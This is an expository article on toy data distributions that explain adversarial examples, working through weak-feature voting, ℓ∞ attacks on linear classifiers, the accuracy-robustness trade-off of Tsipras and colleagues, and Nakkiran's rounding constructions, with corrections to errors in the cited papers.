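# Toy data models in which many weak features outvote a strong one, and how attacks overturn the vote

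## How many weak signals add up, and how small coordinated changes undo them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. For example, changing every pixel of a photograph by less than one percent, which a person can't see, can make an image classifier confidently give the wrong label to a photograph it had labeled correctly. One explanation is that images, and perhaps many other kinds of data, may contain thousands of faint clues to the label, each barely better than a coin toss. A classifier that pools these clues becomes very accurate, but an attacker can reverse its answer by shifting all of them slightly toward the wrong label. Theorists have studied this possibility using toy distributions, artificial data simple enough to analyze exactly. Most of these analyses rest on a calculation that takes only a few lines.

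### Classifiers, attacks and accuracy

In two-class prediction, every input x has one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1. For example, x might be an image of a handwritten digit, labeled +1 if it is a 7 and −1 if it is a 3. The input is a list of d numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel. A weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label, like a pixel near the edge of the image that is on average a little darker in 7s than in 3s.

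A linear classifier multiplies each feature in x by a weight in w, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total, written sign(w·x). For example, weights of (2, −1) and features of (1, 3) give a total of 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier answers −1. The margin is the total times the true label, y(w·x). It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size is how far the total can shift before the answer changes. A vote is any classifier that pools many features. An averaging vote takes the sign of their mean, while a majority vote takes the most common sign among them. The two can disagree. Features of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.9 give −1 by average and +1 by majority.

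An attack replaces x with x + δ, and the attack budget ε caps the size of δ, which can be measured in several ways. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.5, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of coordinates changed, 2. So an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change every feature by up to 0.1, while an ℓ0 attacker with a budget of 2 can change any two features by any amount, but no others.

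Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the worst change the attack budget allows. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly, and an attacker can make it mislabel 60 of those 95, its standard accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%. Features can also be robust or non-robust. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, a feature that is near +1 for one class and near −1 for the other is robust, because it still predicts the label after the attack. A feature that averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other is non-robust, because the attacker can reverse the sign of that average.

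The Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate rule possible when the data distribution is fully known. If 90% of images are 7s and the pixels carry no information about the label, it labels every image a 7. The robust Bayes-optimal classifier maximises robust accuracy instead. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, for instance 500 labelled images to reach 99%.

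Adversarial training is the usual method for raising robust accuracy, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still describes it as the de facto approach. Given a 7, the training program searches for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss, adjusts the weights to classify the altered 7 correctly, and repeats. Formally, it seeks parameters θ that minimise the average over the data of max loss(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget.

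### Why theorists build toy distributions

A toy distribution is a recipe for labelled data that fits in a line or two, such as tossing a coin for the label and then generating each feature by a stated rule. When robust training gives poor results on real images, the cause could be the data, too few examples, poor optimisation or the wrong kind of model. These causes are hard to tell apart because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs or can be sure of having found the worst attack on a large network. With a toy distribution, one can calculate the best achievable standard accuracy, and often the best robust accuracy too, and so separate the causes.

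These toy models usually simplify reality by assuming that the features are independent and identically distributed. A theorem about such data proves that an effect can occur, but whether it occurs in photographs has to be tested empirically.

### Pooling ten thousand weak features

In the basic model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, each of d features independently follows N(ηy, 1), a bell curve with standard deviation 1 centred a small distance η from zero, on the same side as the label. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues combine a block of such features with a single more reliable one.

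If we multiply every feature by y, a positive value always means "right". Each product then follows N(η, 1), so the sum of all d products has mean dη. Because the products are independent, their variances add, and the sum has variance d and standard deviation √d. The signal grows as d and the noise only as √d, so their ratio is η√d. The averaging vote is therefore right with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

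With d = 10,000 features and η = 0.03, a single feature is right with probability Φ(0.03), or 51.2%. The sum of the features has mean 300 and standard deviation 100, so it goes wrong only when it falls at least three standard deviations below its mean, and the average is right about 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues give η ≥ 3/√d as enough for more than 99% accuracy, and here 3/√d is exactly 0.03. A majority vote is right slightly less often, about 99.2% of the time, because it discards how far each feature lies from zero. On average about 5,120 of the 10,000 signs are right, with a standard deviation of 50, so the expected count is 2.4 standard deviations above half.

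Averaging is also the most accurate method possible on unaltered inputs. At a value x, the bell curve for y = +1 is e^(2ηx) times as high as the one for y = −1. Multiplying these ratios over all the features gives e^(2η × sum), which exceeds 1 exactly when the sum of the feature values is positive. Equal-weight averaging is therefore Bayes-optimal here, and a model trained only for standard accuracy should end up close to it.

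This result depends heavily on the features being independent once the label is fixed. If every pair instead had a correlation of just 0.01 given the label, the standard deviation of the average would rise from 0.01 to about 0.1, the average would be right only about 62% of the time, and adding more features of the same kind would barely help.

### What a coordinated change does to a linear classifier

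Let an attacker change each feature by at most ε. The change adds y(w·δ) to the margin, which is a sum of terms yw_iδ_i, one per feature. No term can fall below −ε|w_i|. The attacker reaches that floor on every feature at once by setting δ_i = −εy·sign(w_i), that is, by pushing each feature the full distance in whichever direction hurts. The worst ℓ∞ attack therefore lowers the margin by

ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁,

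the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The classifier withstands the attack on a given input exactly when its margin there exceeds ε‖w‖₁. The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the "dual" of the ℓ∞ norm, and other attacks bring in other duals: an ℓ2 attack costs ε‖w‖₂. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, regards this calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

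For linear models, the formula also makes adversarial training exact, with no need to search for attacks. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Under an ℓ∞ attack, as Feng and Paudice write it out, the margin in this loss becomes the margin minus ε‖w‖₁. Each unit of positive weight on a feature with mean η raises the expected margin by η and the penalty by ε, so once the attacker's budget ε exceeds η, adding weight to the feature lowers the expected margin under attack.

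Suppose every feature in the example has weight 1. The margin is then the sum of the features, with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, and ‖w‖₁ is 10,000. An attack with a budget of ε = 0.06 lowers the margin by 600. Its mean falls to −300 while its standard deviation stays at 100, so averaging the features gives the right answer about 0.1% of the time. The table compares this attack with some milder changes.

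| Change to every feature | One feature is right | The average is right | A count of signs is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.06 in a random direction | 51.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.03 against the label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.06 against the label | 48.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The attack is hard to notice in any single feature because it moves the feature by only 0.06, while the feature varies with a standard deviation of 1. A feature's sign changes only if its value was within 0.06 of zero on the label's side, which is true of about 240 features in 10,000. Changing those 240 signs is enough to overturn the vote because the majority for the right answer was small. The expected number of correct signs falls from about 5,120 to about 4,880.

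This weakness comes from the data rather than from averaging the features. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker can shift both classes to the same distribution, with every feature centred on zero. No classifier, linear or not, can then tell them apart, so none can exceed 50% robust accuracy. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker can give each class the other's original distribution.

The attack's total effect and the total signal both grow in proportion to d, so a budget of 2η reverses the vote whatever the number of features. A large d lets the vote succeed with a very small η, of the order of 1/√d, and the budget needed to reverse it shrinks in proportion. In the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), the weak features have mean 10/√d and the attacker has a budget of 20/√d. With 10,000 features, these are 0.1 and 0.2, and the attack moves the average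 from ten standard deviations on the correct side of zero to ten on the wrong side. With a million features, the attacker needs a budget of only 0.02.

### Why random noise of the same size does almost nothing

If a separate coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.06, the changes mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, compared with a shift of 600 from the coordinated attack. The noise already has a standard deviation of 100, so adding these changes raises the total to about 100.2, and the accuracy of the average falls from 99.87% to 99.86%. Random changes would have to be about 3 per feature to threaten a typical input, which is √d = 100 times the 0.03 an attacker needs.

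The same factor appears in much more general settings. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to flip the label of any linear classifier, a change in a random direction must be of the order of √d times longer, in ℓ2 norm, than the shortest change that does so. They extended the result to classifiers with gently curved boundaries, and reported that it accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image networks. They also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change only within a random subspace of m dimensions, where the factor becomes √(d/m). An attacker who controls one hundredth of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the minimum.

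*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives the √d scaling for other kinds of noise, provided the classifier's weight vector is random. The ℓ∞ case needs some condition like this. If all the weight is on one feature, there are no changes to coordinate, and half the time a random change of +ε or −ε does as much harm as a deliberate one. The gap between random and adversarial changes is large when a classifier spreads its weight over many features, as a vote does.

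### Two ancestors: Condorcet's jury and the linear explanation

The idea that many weak signals add up to a strong one dates from at least 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses by majority between a correct and an incorrect option. If the voters are right independently of one another, all with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and tends to 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes converges to the individual probability, which is above one half. A large group can therefore be reliable even when each voter is only slightly better than chance. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* calculates that a majority of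 9,999 voters is right about 97.7% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, and about 84.1% of the time if each is right 50.5% of the time.

Critics of the theorem mostly object to its assumption that voters are independent. Voters share evidence, language and circumstances, and these common causes make them err together. Holding the common causes fixed can restore independence, but in some misleading circumstances each voter is then more often wrong than right. An ℓ∞ attack creates a misleading circumstance deliberately. In the worked example, the attack leaves the features independent given the label and only lowers each feature's probability of voting correctly, from 51.2% to 48.8%. Because this is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

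*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers at the time suspected extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of features, even though each feature changes by only ε.

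They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. For neural networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss and called this the "fast gradient sign method". A maxout network, one type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered this way. Training on such examples lowered that to 17.9%, while training on digits with a random ±0.25 added to each pixel left it at 86.2%, as expected from the cancellation argument. The 17.9% applies only to this one-step attack, and stronger attacks that take many small steps came later.

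An attack built on a linear approximation works very well, which is good evidence that these networks are close to linear over short distances. It is weaker evidence that linearity causes the problem, because the argument takes the weights as given. An output shift of εmn is harmless if the margin is larger, and the argument neither rules that out nor explains why training would spread weight over so many fragile inputs. The weak-feature distribution accounts for both. Its most accurate classifier spreads the weight evenly, and the margin is small compared with ε‖w‖₁ because each feature contributes so little.

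## One reliable feature beside many weak ones

If the data contain only weak features, no classifier can do better than chance once the attacker's budget reaches η. Tsipras and colleagues added a single feature that a small attack can't spoil, which makes a robust classifier possible. The remaining questions are how much accuracy it loses and whether ordinary training finds it.

### The distribution

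A fair coin decides the label y. The first feature, x_1, is a sign-flip feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are the weak ones from the basic model. They are independent of x_1 given the label, and S is their sum.

Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example. An earlier version of their paper, *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (2018), uses 0.7, and Cagnetta and colleagues use 0.9. The argument is the same for any p between one half and 1.

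With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the sign of the weak features' average, but can only move x_1 from 1 to 0.94. Changing the sign of x_1 takes a budget above 1, more than sixteen times as much. So x_1 is a robust feature and the others are non-robust. This division holds for ℓ∞ attacks, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reuses the distribution to study other kinds of attack.

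### The most accurate rule

To find the Bayes-optimal rule, compare how likely an input is under each label. An input with x_1 = +1 is p/(1−p) times as likely under y = +1 as under y = −1, and for x_1 = −1 the ratio is the other way up. The weak features together contribute a factor of e^(2ηS), as in the basic model. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the logarithm gives the most accurate rule:

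sign( log(p/(1−p))·x_1 + 2η·S ).

For p = 0.95 the first coefficient is log 19, about 2.94, and for η = 0.03 the second is 0.06. The reliable feature therefore has the same effect as a shift of about 49 in S. Since S has mean 300y and standard deviation 100, this shift is only about half a standard deviation, and the weak features almost always outvote x_1 when it is wrong.

In the 95% of inputs where x_1 is right, the rule is right if yS exceeds −49, which has probability Φ(3.49), or 99.98%. In the other 5%, yS has to exceed +49, which has probability Φ(2.51), or 99.4%. The overall accuracy is therefore 99.95%. An attack with a budget of η moves the mean of yS from 300 to 0, and one with a budget of 2η moves it to −300. The rest of the bottom row in the table below follows from these shifted means.

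| Rule | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read x_1 alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average the weak features alone | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| Bayes-optimal rule | 99.95% | 67% | 0.6% |

The bottom row assumes the rule uses only the sign of x_1, so the attacker gains nothing by changing x_1. If the rule uses the altered value, the two figures under attack drop slightly, to 66.4% and 0.5%.

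Adding x_1 to the vote removes more than half of the errors on unaltered data but gives almost no protection against attack. The stronger attack moves S by 600, about twelve times as much as x_1 contributes.

### A limit on every classifier

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can keep most of the accuracy and still resist the attack. If a classifier gets a share γ of unaltered inputs wrong, its robust accuracy is at most pγ/(1−p) once ε is at least 2η (Theorem 2.1).

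For p = 0.95 the limit is 19γ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy has to approach zero.

The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x_1 unchanged. Let G₊ and G₋ be the distributions of the weak features when y = +1 and y = −1, respectively. As in the basic model, the attack swaps G₊ and G₋ exactly.

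Now take any classifier at all. Its behaviour matters only through four probabilities of answering +1:

- q₊₊, when x_1 = +1 and the weak features come from G₊
- q₊₋, when x_1 = +1 and the weak features come from G₋
- q₋₊, when x_1 = −1 and the weak features come from G₊
- q₋₋, when x_1 = −1 and the weak features come from G₋

The attack leaves these four numbers as they were and changes only how often each case occurs with each label. On unaltered data, the classifier is right with probability

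½[p·q₊₊ + (1−p)·q₋₊] + ½[p(1−q₋₋) + (1−p)(1−q₊₋)],

where the first bracket covers y = +1 and the second y = −1. After the swap, it is right with probability

½[p·q₊₋ + (1−p)·q₋₋] + ½[p(1−q₋₊) + (1−p)(1−q₊₊)].

Two averages make these expressions easier to read. Let A = ½(1 − q₊₊ + q₋₋). This is how often the classifier contradicts both x_1 and the weak features when they point the same way. Let B = ½(1 − q₋₊ + q₊₋), which is how often it sides with x_1 when they conflict. Substituting gives

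standard error: γ = pA + (1−p)B

accuracy after the swap: (1−p)A + pB.

Multiplying the first line by p/(1−p) gives p²A/(1−p) + pB. Because p is at least one half, p²/(1−p) is at least 1−p, so the product is at least as large as the second line. The accuracy after the swap is therefore at most pγ/(1−p). The attacker's best attack lowers accuracy at least as much as the swap does, which completes the proof.

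The terms in B can be understood by looking at when x_1 conflicts with the weak features. On unaltered data, this happens mainly when x_1 is wrong, which is 5% of the time, so siding with x_1 lowers accuracy. After the swap, it happens when x_1 is right, which is 95% of the time, so siding with x_1 raises accuracy. A classifier can become more robust by trusting x_1 in conflicts, but it gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy it gives up.

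The proof assumes that x_1 is independent of the weak features given the label, and that an attacker can swap the two classes' weak features. It does not require Gaussian distributions or independence among the weak features, and it applies to deep networks as well as linear classifiers.

### Where the limit is tight

Robust accuracy also can't exceed standard accuracy, so it is at most the smaller of 1−γ and pγ/(1−p). As γ grows, the first limit falls and the second rises. They cross at γ = 1−p, where both equal p. So no classifier can have robust accuracy above p, and the classifier that uses only x_1 reaches it. Tsipras and colleagues cite this case when they call the theorem tight.

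In the worked example, the bound is also nearly exact in between, for rules that follow x_1 unless S opposes it by more than some threshold. The Bayes-optimal rule has a threshold of 49, and raising the threshold puts more trust in x_1.

| S overrules x_1 when it opposes by more than | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.06 | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
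| 150 | 99.67% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 300 | 97.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 450 | 95.3% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| Never | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In this example, going from the first row to the last lowers standard accuracy by about five points and raises robust accuracy by more than 94. With p = 0.7, the same change would lower standard accuracy by thirty points, so whether it is worth making depends on how good the reliable feature is.

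### Why more data does not help

In this model, more training data make a classifier more fragile if it maximises standard accuracy. The data bring it closer to the Bayes-optimal rule, and an attack changes all but 0.6% of that rule's answers. The conflict between standard accuracy and robustness comes from the distribution, so even a learner that knows p, η and d exactly has to choose between them.

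The construction rules out any classifier that is both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that this goes against the common assumption that such classifiers exist for real images, since people seem to be examples. They reply that nobody has concrete evidence that people are both. People often do far from perfectly on vision benchmarks, and models beat them on some. Models may do so by using brittle features that human vision ignores, in which case robust training would lose accuracy by giving those features up. This is a conjecture about image models, and the theorem doesn't test it, since it only shows that such data could exist.

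### Objections and variations

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples under its definition, because the attack may change their correct label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) make a different complaint in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*. They accept that the trade-off persists even with infinite data, but find it misleading that the weak features alone reach almost perfect accuracy. In their experiments, networks needed both robust and non-robust features to do best. The evidence for this is rather thin, because on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one of their networks reached 95.2% accuracy with both kinds and 94.7% with the non-robust kind alone.

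Wang and colleagues' alternative is a vote of seven features, each with the right sign 80% of the time. Four have size 0.01 and three have size 1. Counting all seven signs is Bayes-optimal and right 96.7% of the time, but an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can make all four small features point the wrong way, which reduces accuracy to zero. Counting only the three large features is right 89.6% of the time, with or without an attack. (Wang and colleagues print 94.4% and 88.0% because they left factors out of the binomial formula.) The trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains even though neither group of features is close to perfect alone.

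The limit loosens if the attacker can't alter some of the weak features, a case that *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) examines for this distribution. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 weak features can't be altered. Their sum has mean 75 in the direction of the correct label and standard deviation 50. The best rule that combines these features with x_1 is right 97.9% of the time with or without an attack, compared with 95% for x_1 alone.

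### What ordinary training finds

The limit applies to all classifiers, but says nothing about which one a training method will produce. For that, Tsipras and colleagues analysed the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises

average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂².

The first term, called the hinge loss, penalises every input whose margin is below 1. The second penalises long weight vectors, and λ sets how heavily. They assumed unlimited data and chose λ so that the best weight vector has length 1.

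Their Theorem 2.2 shows that if η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when ε is at least 2η. The theorem also shows that minimising the loss under attack instead gives a classifier that relies on x_1 alone, with standard and robust accuracy both equal to p.

The proof of the first half begins with symmetry. All the weak features have the same distribution, so exchanging the weights of two of them leaves the loss unchanged. If the two weights differed, averaging the original weight vector with the exchanged one would give a shorter vector, and the hinge loss would be no higher because it is convex. The best classifier therefore weights all the weak features equally. Together they act as a single feature, z = S/√d, which follows N(4y, 1) when η = 4/√d. Let v be its weight and w_1 the weight of the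 reliable feature, so that w_1² + v² = 1.

Suppose v were below 1/√2, which would make w_1 the larger weight. The classifier would then incur loss whenever x_1 is wrong, and its average hinge loss would exceed 0.016(1−p). Putting all the weight on z gives an average hinge loss below 0.0004, which is lower for p up to 0.975. So v must be at least 1/√2, and w_1 at most 1/√2.

The product yz exceeds 1 about 99.9% of the time, and whenever it does, z outweighs x_1 and the answer is right. An attacker with a budget of 2η shifts every weak feature toward −y (the published appendix mistakenly has "towards y"), so that z follows N(−4y, 1). By the same reasoning, the answer is now wrong about 99.9% of the time.

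*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) shows that ordinary training also relies on the weak features when they are not Gaussian, provided there are enough of them and λ is large enough.

### What training under attack finds

The second half of the theorem rests on a lemma whose published proof needs repair. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the hinge loss becomes

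max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁).

A weak feature with positive weight w_i adds C = εw_i − w_i·yx_i to the expression inside the maximum. Since yx_i has mean η, C has mean w_i(ε − η), which is nonnegative when ε ≥ η. Given the label, C is independent of R, the rest of the expression.

The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of max(0, R + C) for any fixed value of R is at least max(0, R + the mean of C). The mean of C is not negative, so this average is at least max(0, R), the loss without the feature. Setting w_i to zero therefore can't raise the hinge loss, and it lowers the penalty by shortening the weight vector. So the best classifier can't have a positive w_i. A negative w_i is worse, because C then has mean |w_i|(ε + η).

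In the appendix, Tsipras and colleagues give C a mean of 2η − ε, which is zero or negative, and conclude that removing C can only lower the loss. But removing a term with a negative mean could raise the loss. The conclusion still holds once the mean is corrected. Balcan and colleagues prove it more generally, for any features that are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes.

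The corrected version is also a little stronger, because weak features lose all their weight once the training budget reaches η, half the theorem's assumed budget. In the running example, a classifier trained against a budget of 0.03 gives the weak features no weight.

The same calculation applies to x_1. The mean of y·x_1 is 2p − 1, or 0.9 when p = 0.95, so training against a budget of 0.9 or more would give x_1 no weight either, and every weight would be zero. The theorem's guarantee of accuracy p against any ε below 1 is correct for attacks on a finished classifier that uses x_1, but the training budget has to lie between η and 2p − 1.

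Both proofs concern the exact minimum of the attacked loss, which some adversarial training procedures don't reach. Balcan and colleagues studied a version that alternates between finding the worst attack on the current weights and refitting the classifier fully to the altered data. Suppose the weak features start with positive weights and ε is above η. The attack makes these features point toward the wrong label on average, so refitting gives them negative or zero weights. If the weights are negative, the next attack pushes the features toward the correct label and refitting makes the weights positive again, a cycle that can repeat forever.

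They tested this with p = 0.7 and 2,000 weak features of mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, under an attack budget of 0.02. Alternating training gave 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while minimising the attacked loss directly gave 70% for both, as the theorem predicts. The length of each refit seems to matter a great deal. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the two methods were about equally robust if alternating training took one gradient step between attacks, but alternating training was less robust if it took more.

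### Why one attack works on many classifiers

Researchers have often found that an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, an effect called transfer. Tsipras and colleagues point out that their distribution would produce it. Every classifier trained normally on these data relies on the same weak features with mostly positive weights, even if the classifiers learned from entirely separate samples. An attacker who knows the label but nothing about the models can therefore harm them all by pushing each feature toward −y.

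With limited data the agreement is only partial. Suppose two people each collect 1,000 examples of the 10,000 weak features, leave out x_1, and build a classifier that weights each feature by the average of yx_i in their own sample. The noise in each average is about as large as η, so only 83% of the weights are positive. Both classifiers are still right about 98% of the time on unaltered data. With a budget of 0.06, the best attack on the second classifier leaves it right 0.2% of the time, while the best attack on the first leaves the second right about 26% of the time.

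Pushing every feature toward −y, without looking at either classifier, works better than an attack borrowed from the other classifier and leaves both right about 2% of the time. The borrowed attack does worse because it also exploits noise in the weights of the classifier it was fitted to, which the other classifier doesn't share. As the samples grow, more of the weights' signs agree and the differences shrink.

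### A check on handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data, using the 5s and 7s from MNIST. They trained two linear classifiers, each with one weight for each of the 784 pixels. They trained one normally and the other against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.2, which can change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They measured how useful a pixel is by |E[yx_i]|, its average product with the label. When the two digits are equally common, this is half the difference between the pixel's average brightness in each. For example, a pixel that averages 0.7 in 7s and 0.2 in 5s scores 0.25. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can darken it to 0.5 in the 7s and brighten it to 0.4 in the 5s, which leaves a difference of 0.1. The same attacker can erase the difference in any pixel that scores below 0.2. By this reasoning, a robust classifier should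 use only pixels that score at least ε, the attacker's budget.

The lemma is a rough guide for real pixels, because it assumes that features are independent given the label, and a pen stroke darkens neighbouring pixels together. Still, the trained classifiers behaved much as predicted. The normally trained one gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, including some in the background. The adversarially trained one put its weight on a small number of strongly correlated pixels and gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε.

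Some of the weak correlations that the normal classifier used may not have been real. In a finite sample, chance alone gives most pixels a slight correlation with the label, just as N tosses of a fair coin usually give an imbalance of around √N between heads and tails. Tsipras and colleagues call this "hallucinated" information. The weak features in the toy model, by contrast, do predict the label, but it is impossible to distinguish the two kinds of correlation from the weights alone.

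On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%. The ℓ1 norm of the weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7, so the worst attack lowered the margin by 2.7 instead of 8.2. On the test images, Tsipras and colleagues list the adversarially trained classifier at 70.05% standard and 74.65% robust accuracy. At least one of those numbers must be wrong, because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy when an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The size of the accuracy loss on test images is therefore unclear.

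They then ranked the pixels by correlation with the label and trained classifiers without adversarial training, starting with only the top few pixels and gradually adding weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. With few enough pixels, a normally trained classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. These results are the experiment's most direct evidence that the weak pixels cause the fragility, because only the available pixels changed. They also suggest a way to gain robustness with less computation than adversarial training, at least where single pixels are meaningful features and a linear classifier is good enough.

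## Votes made of random sign flips, and the difference rounding makes

In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy and robustness conflict for every classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) built a distribution where they conflict only for simple classifiers. Nakkiran assumed that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust, and asked why training fails to find them. Other researchers had suggested that learning a robust classifier takes more examples or more computation. Nakkiran proposed that the robust classifier is more complex, so a search among simple classifiers will miss it however long it runs.

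### Ten thousand slightly biased coins

In Nakkiran's Construction 1, a fair coin flip sets the label y. Each of n sign-flip features then equals y with probability 0.51, independently of the others, and no feature is strong.

The product yx_i is +1 with probability 0.51 and −1 with probability 0.49, so its mean is 0.02. (Nakkiran's note mistakenly gives 0.01 and uses that value in its theorems. The figures below use 0.02.) The sum of all n products has mean 0.02n and a standard deviation very close to √n. With n = 10,000, these are 200 and 100, so the majority vote is right about 97.7% of the time, as in a Condorcet jury whose voters are each right 51% of the time.

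The error rate falls exponentially as the number of features, n, grows. It is at most e^(−n/5000) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of bounded independent terms strays far from its mean. With 100,000 features, the vote misclassifies fewer than one input in a billion.

Random noise does little harm here either. If every feature moves by a random amount between −½ and ½, the vote over 10,000 features is still right about 97.3% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of ½ lowers the sum by 5,000, which takes its mean from 200 to −4,800.

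Other weights do not help much. A linear classifier's expected margin is at most 0.02‖w‖₁, and the attack costs ε‖w‖₁, so any budget above 0.02 makes the average margin negative. Hoeffding's inequality then limits robust accuracy to

exp( −(ε − 0.02)²‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²) ).

For equal weights on k features, ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² is k, and the limit on robust accuracy falls towards zero as k grows. For a rule that uses one feature, the ratio is 1 and the limit at ε = ½ is 89%, which is loose because the rule is right 51% of the time, attacked or not. So the theorem shows only that robust error stays above some positive constant however many features there are, not that every linear rule's robust accuracy drops to zero.

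Nakkiran states the theorem for budgets ε from 0.01 to 1, but with the corrected mean it is false between 0.01 and 0.02. In that range, the equal-weight vote keeps an average margin of (0.02 − ε)n, so it becomes robust once n is large enough.

A small nonlinear step, rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before counting, solves the problem. A perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change a feature's sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and robust accuracy equals standard accuracy for every ε below 1. At ε = 1 the attacker can set every feature to zero, and no classifier can do better than chance.

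Rounding works because no feature takes a value between −1 and +1. It would not protect the Gaussian features of the basic model, which cluster around zero, where even a small shift can change a feature's sign.

### A trade-off that comes from the classifier

Nakkiran also showed that linear votes on these data trade accuracy for robustness. Take votes whose weights are all 0 or 1, so that each one counts k features and ignores the rest. Under attack, the vote is right with probability at most e^(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). Without an attack, it is wrong with probability at least 0.49^k, because it must be wrong when all k features are. Eliminating k gives

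robust accuracy ≤ (standard error)^γ, with γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)).

At ε = ½, γ is about 0.16, so a vote with 1% standard error has at most 48% robust accuracy. This bound is very loose, because a vote almost never fails with every feature against it. Actual robust accuracy falls much faster, even under a milder attack with ε = 0.1.

| Features counted | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.1, with rounding |
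|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | 21% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 0.6% | 74% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | about 0% | 97.7% |

The last column shows that the data don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness, though someone who tried only unrounded votes, as in the second and third columns, might conclude that they do. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off researchers see in practice could likewise come from the structure of current classifiers. Construction 1 alone is weak evidence for this, because a deep network can easily compute a rounding step and so does not belong to the family that fails.

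### Construction 2: when rounding is not enough

Nakkiran anticipated the complaint that rounding is a trick that works only on binary data. Construction 2 is an example where the gap in complexity between simple and robust classifiers is exponential. This gap would hardly matter if a robust classifier were always a simple one applied to cleaned-up input.

The label is a single bit g(z), where z is a string of n random bits and g is a function so hard that no program running in less than exponential time can predict g(z) noticeably better than by guessing. A randomly chosen function is hard enough. The input is the number ε·g(z) followed by z.

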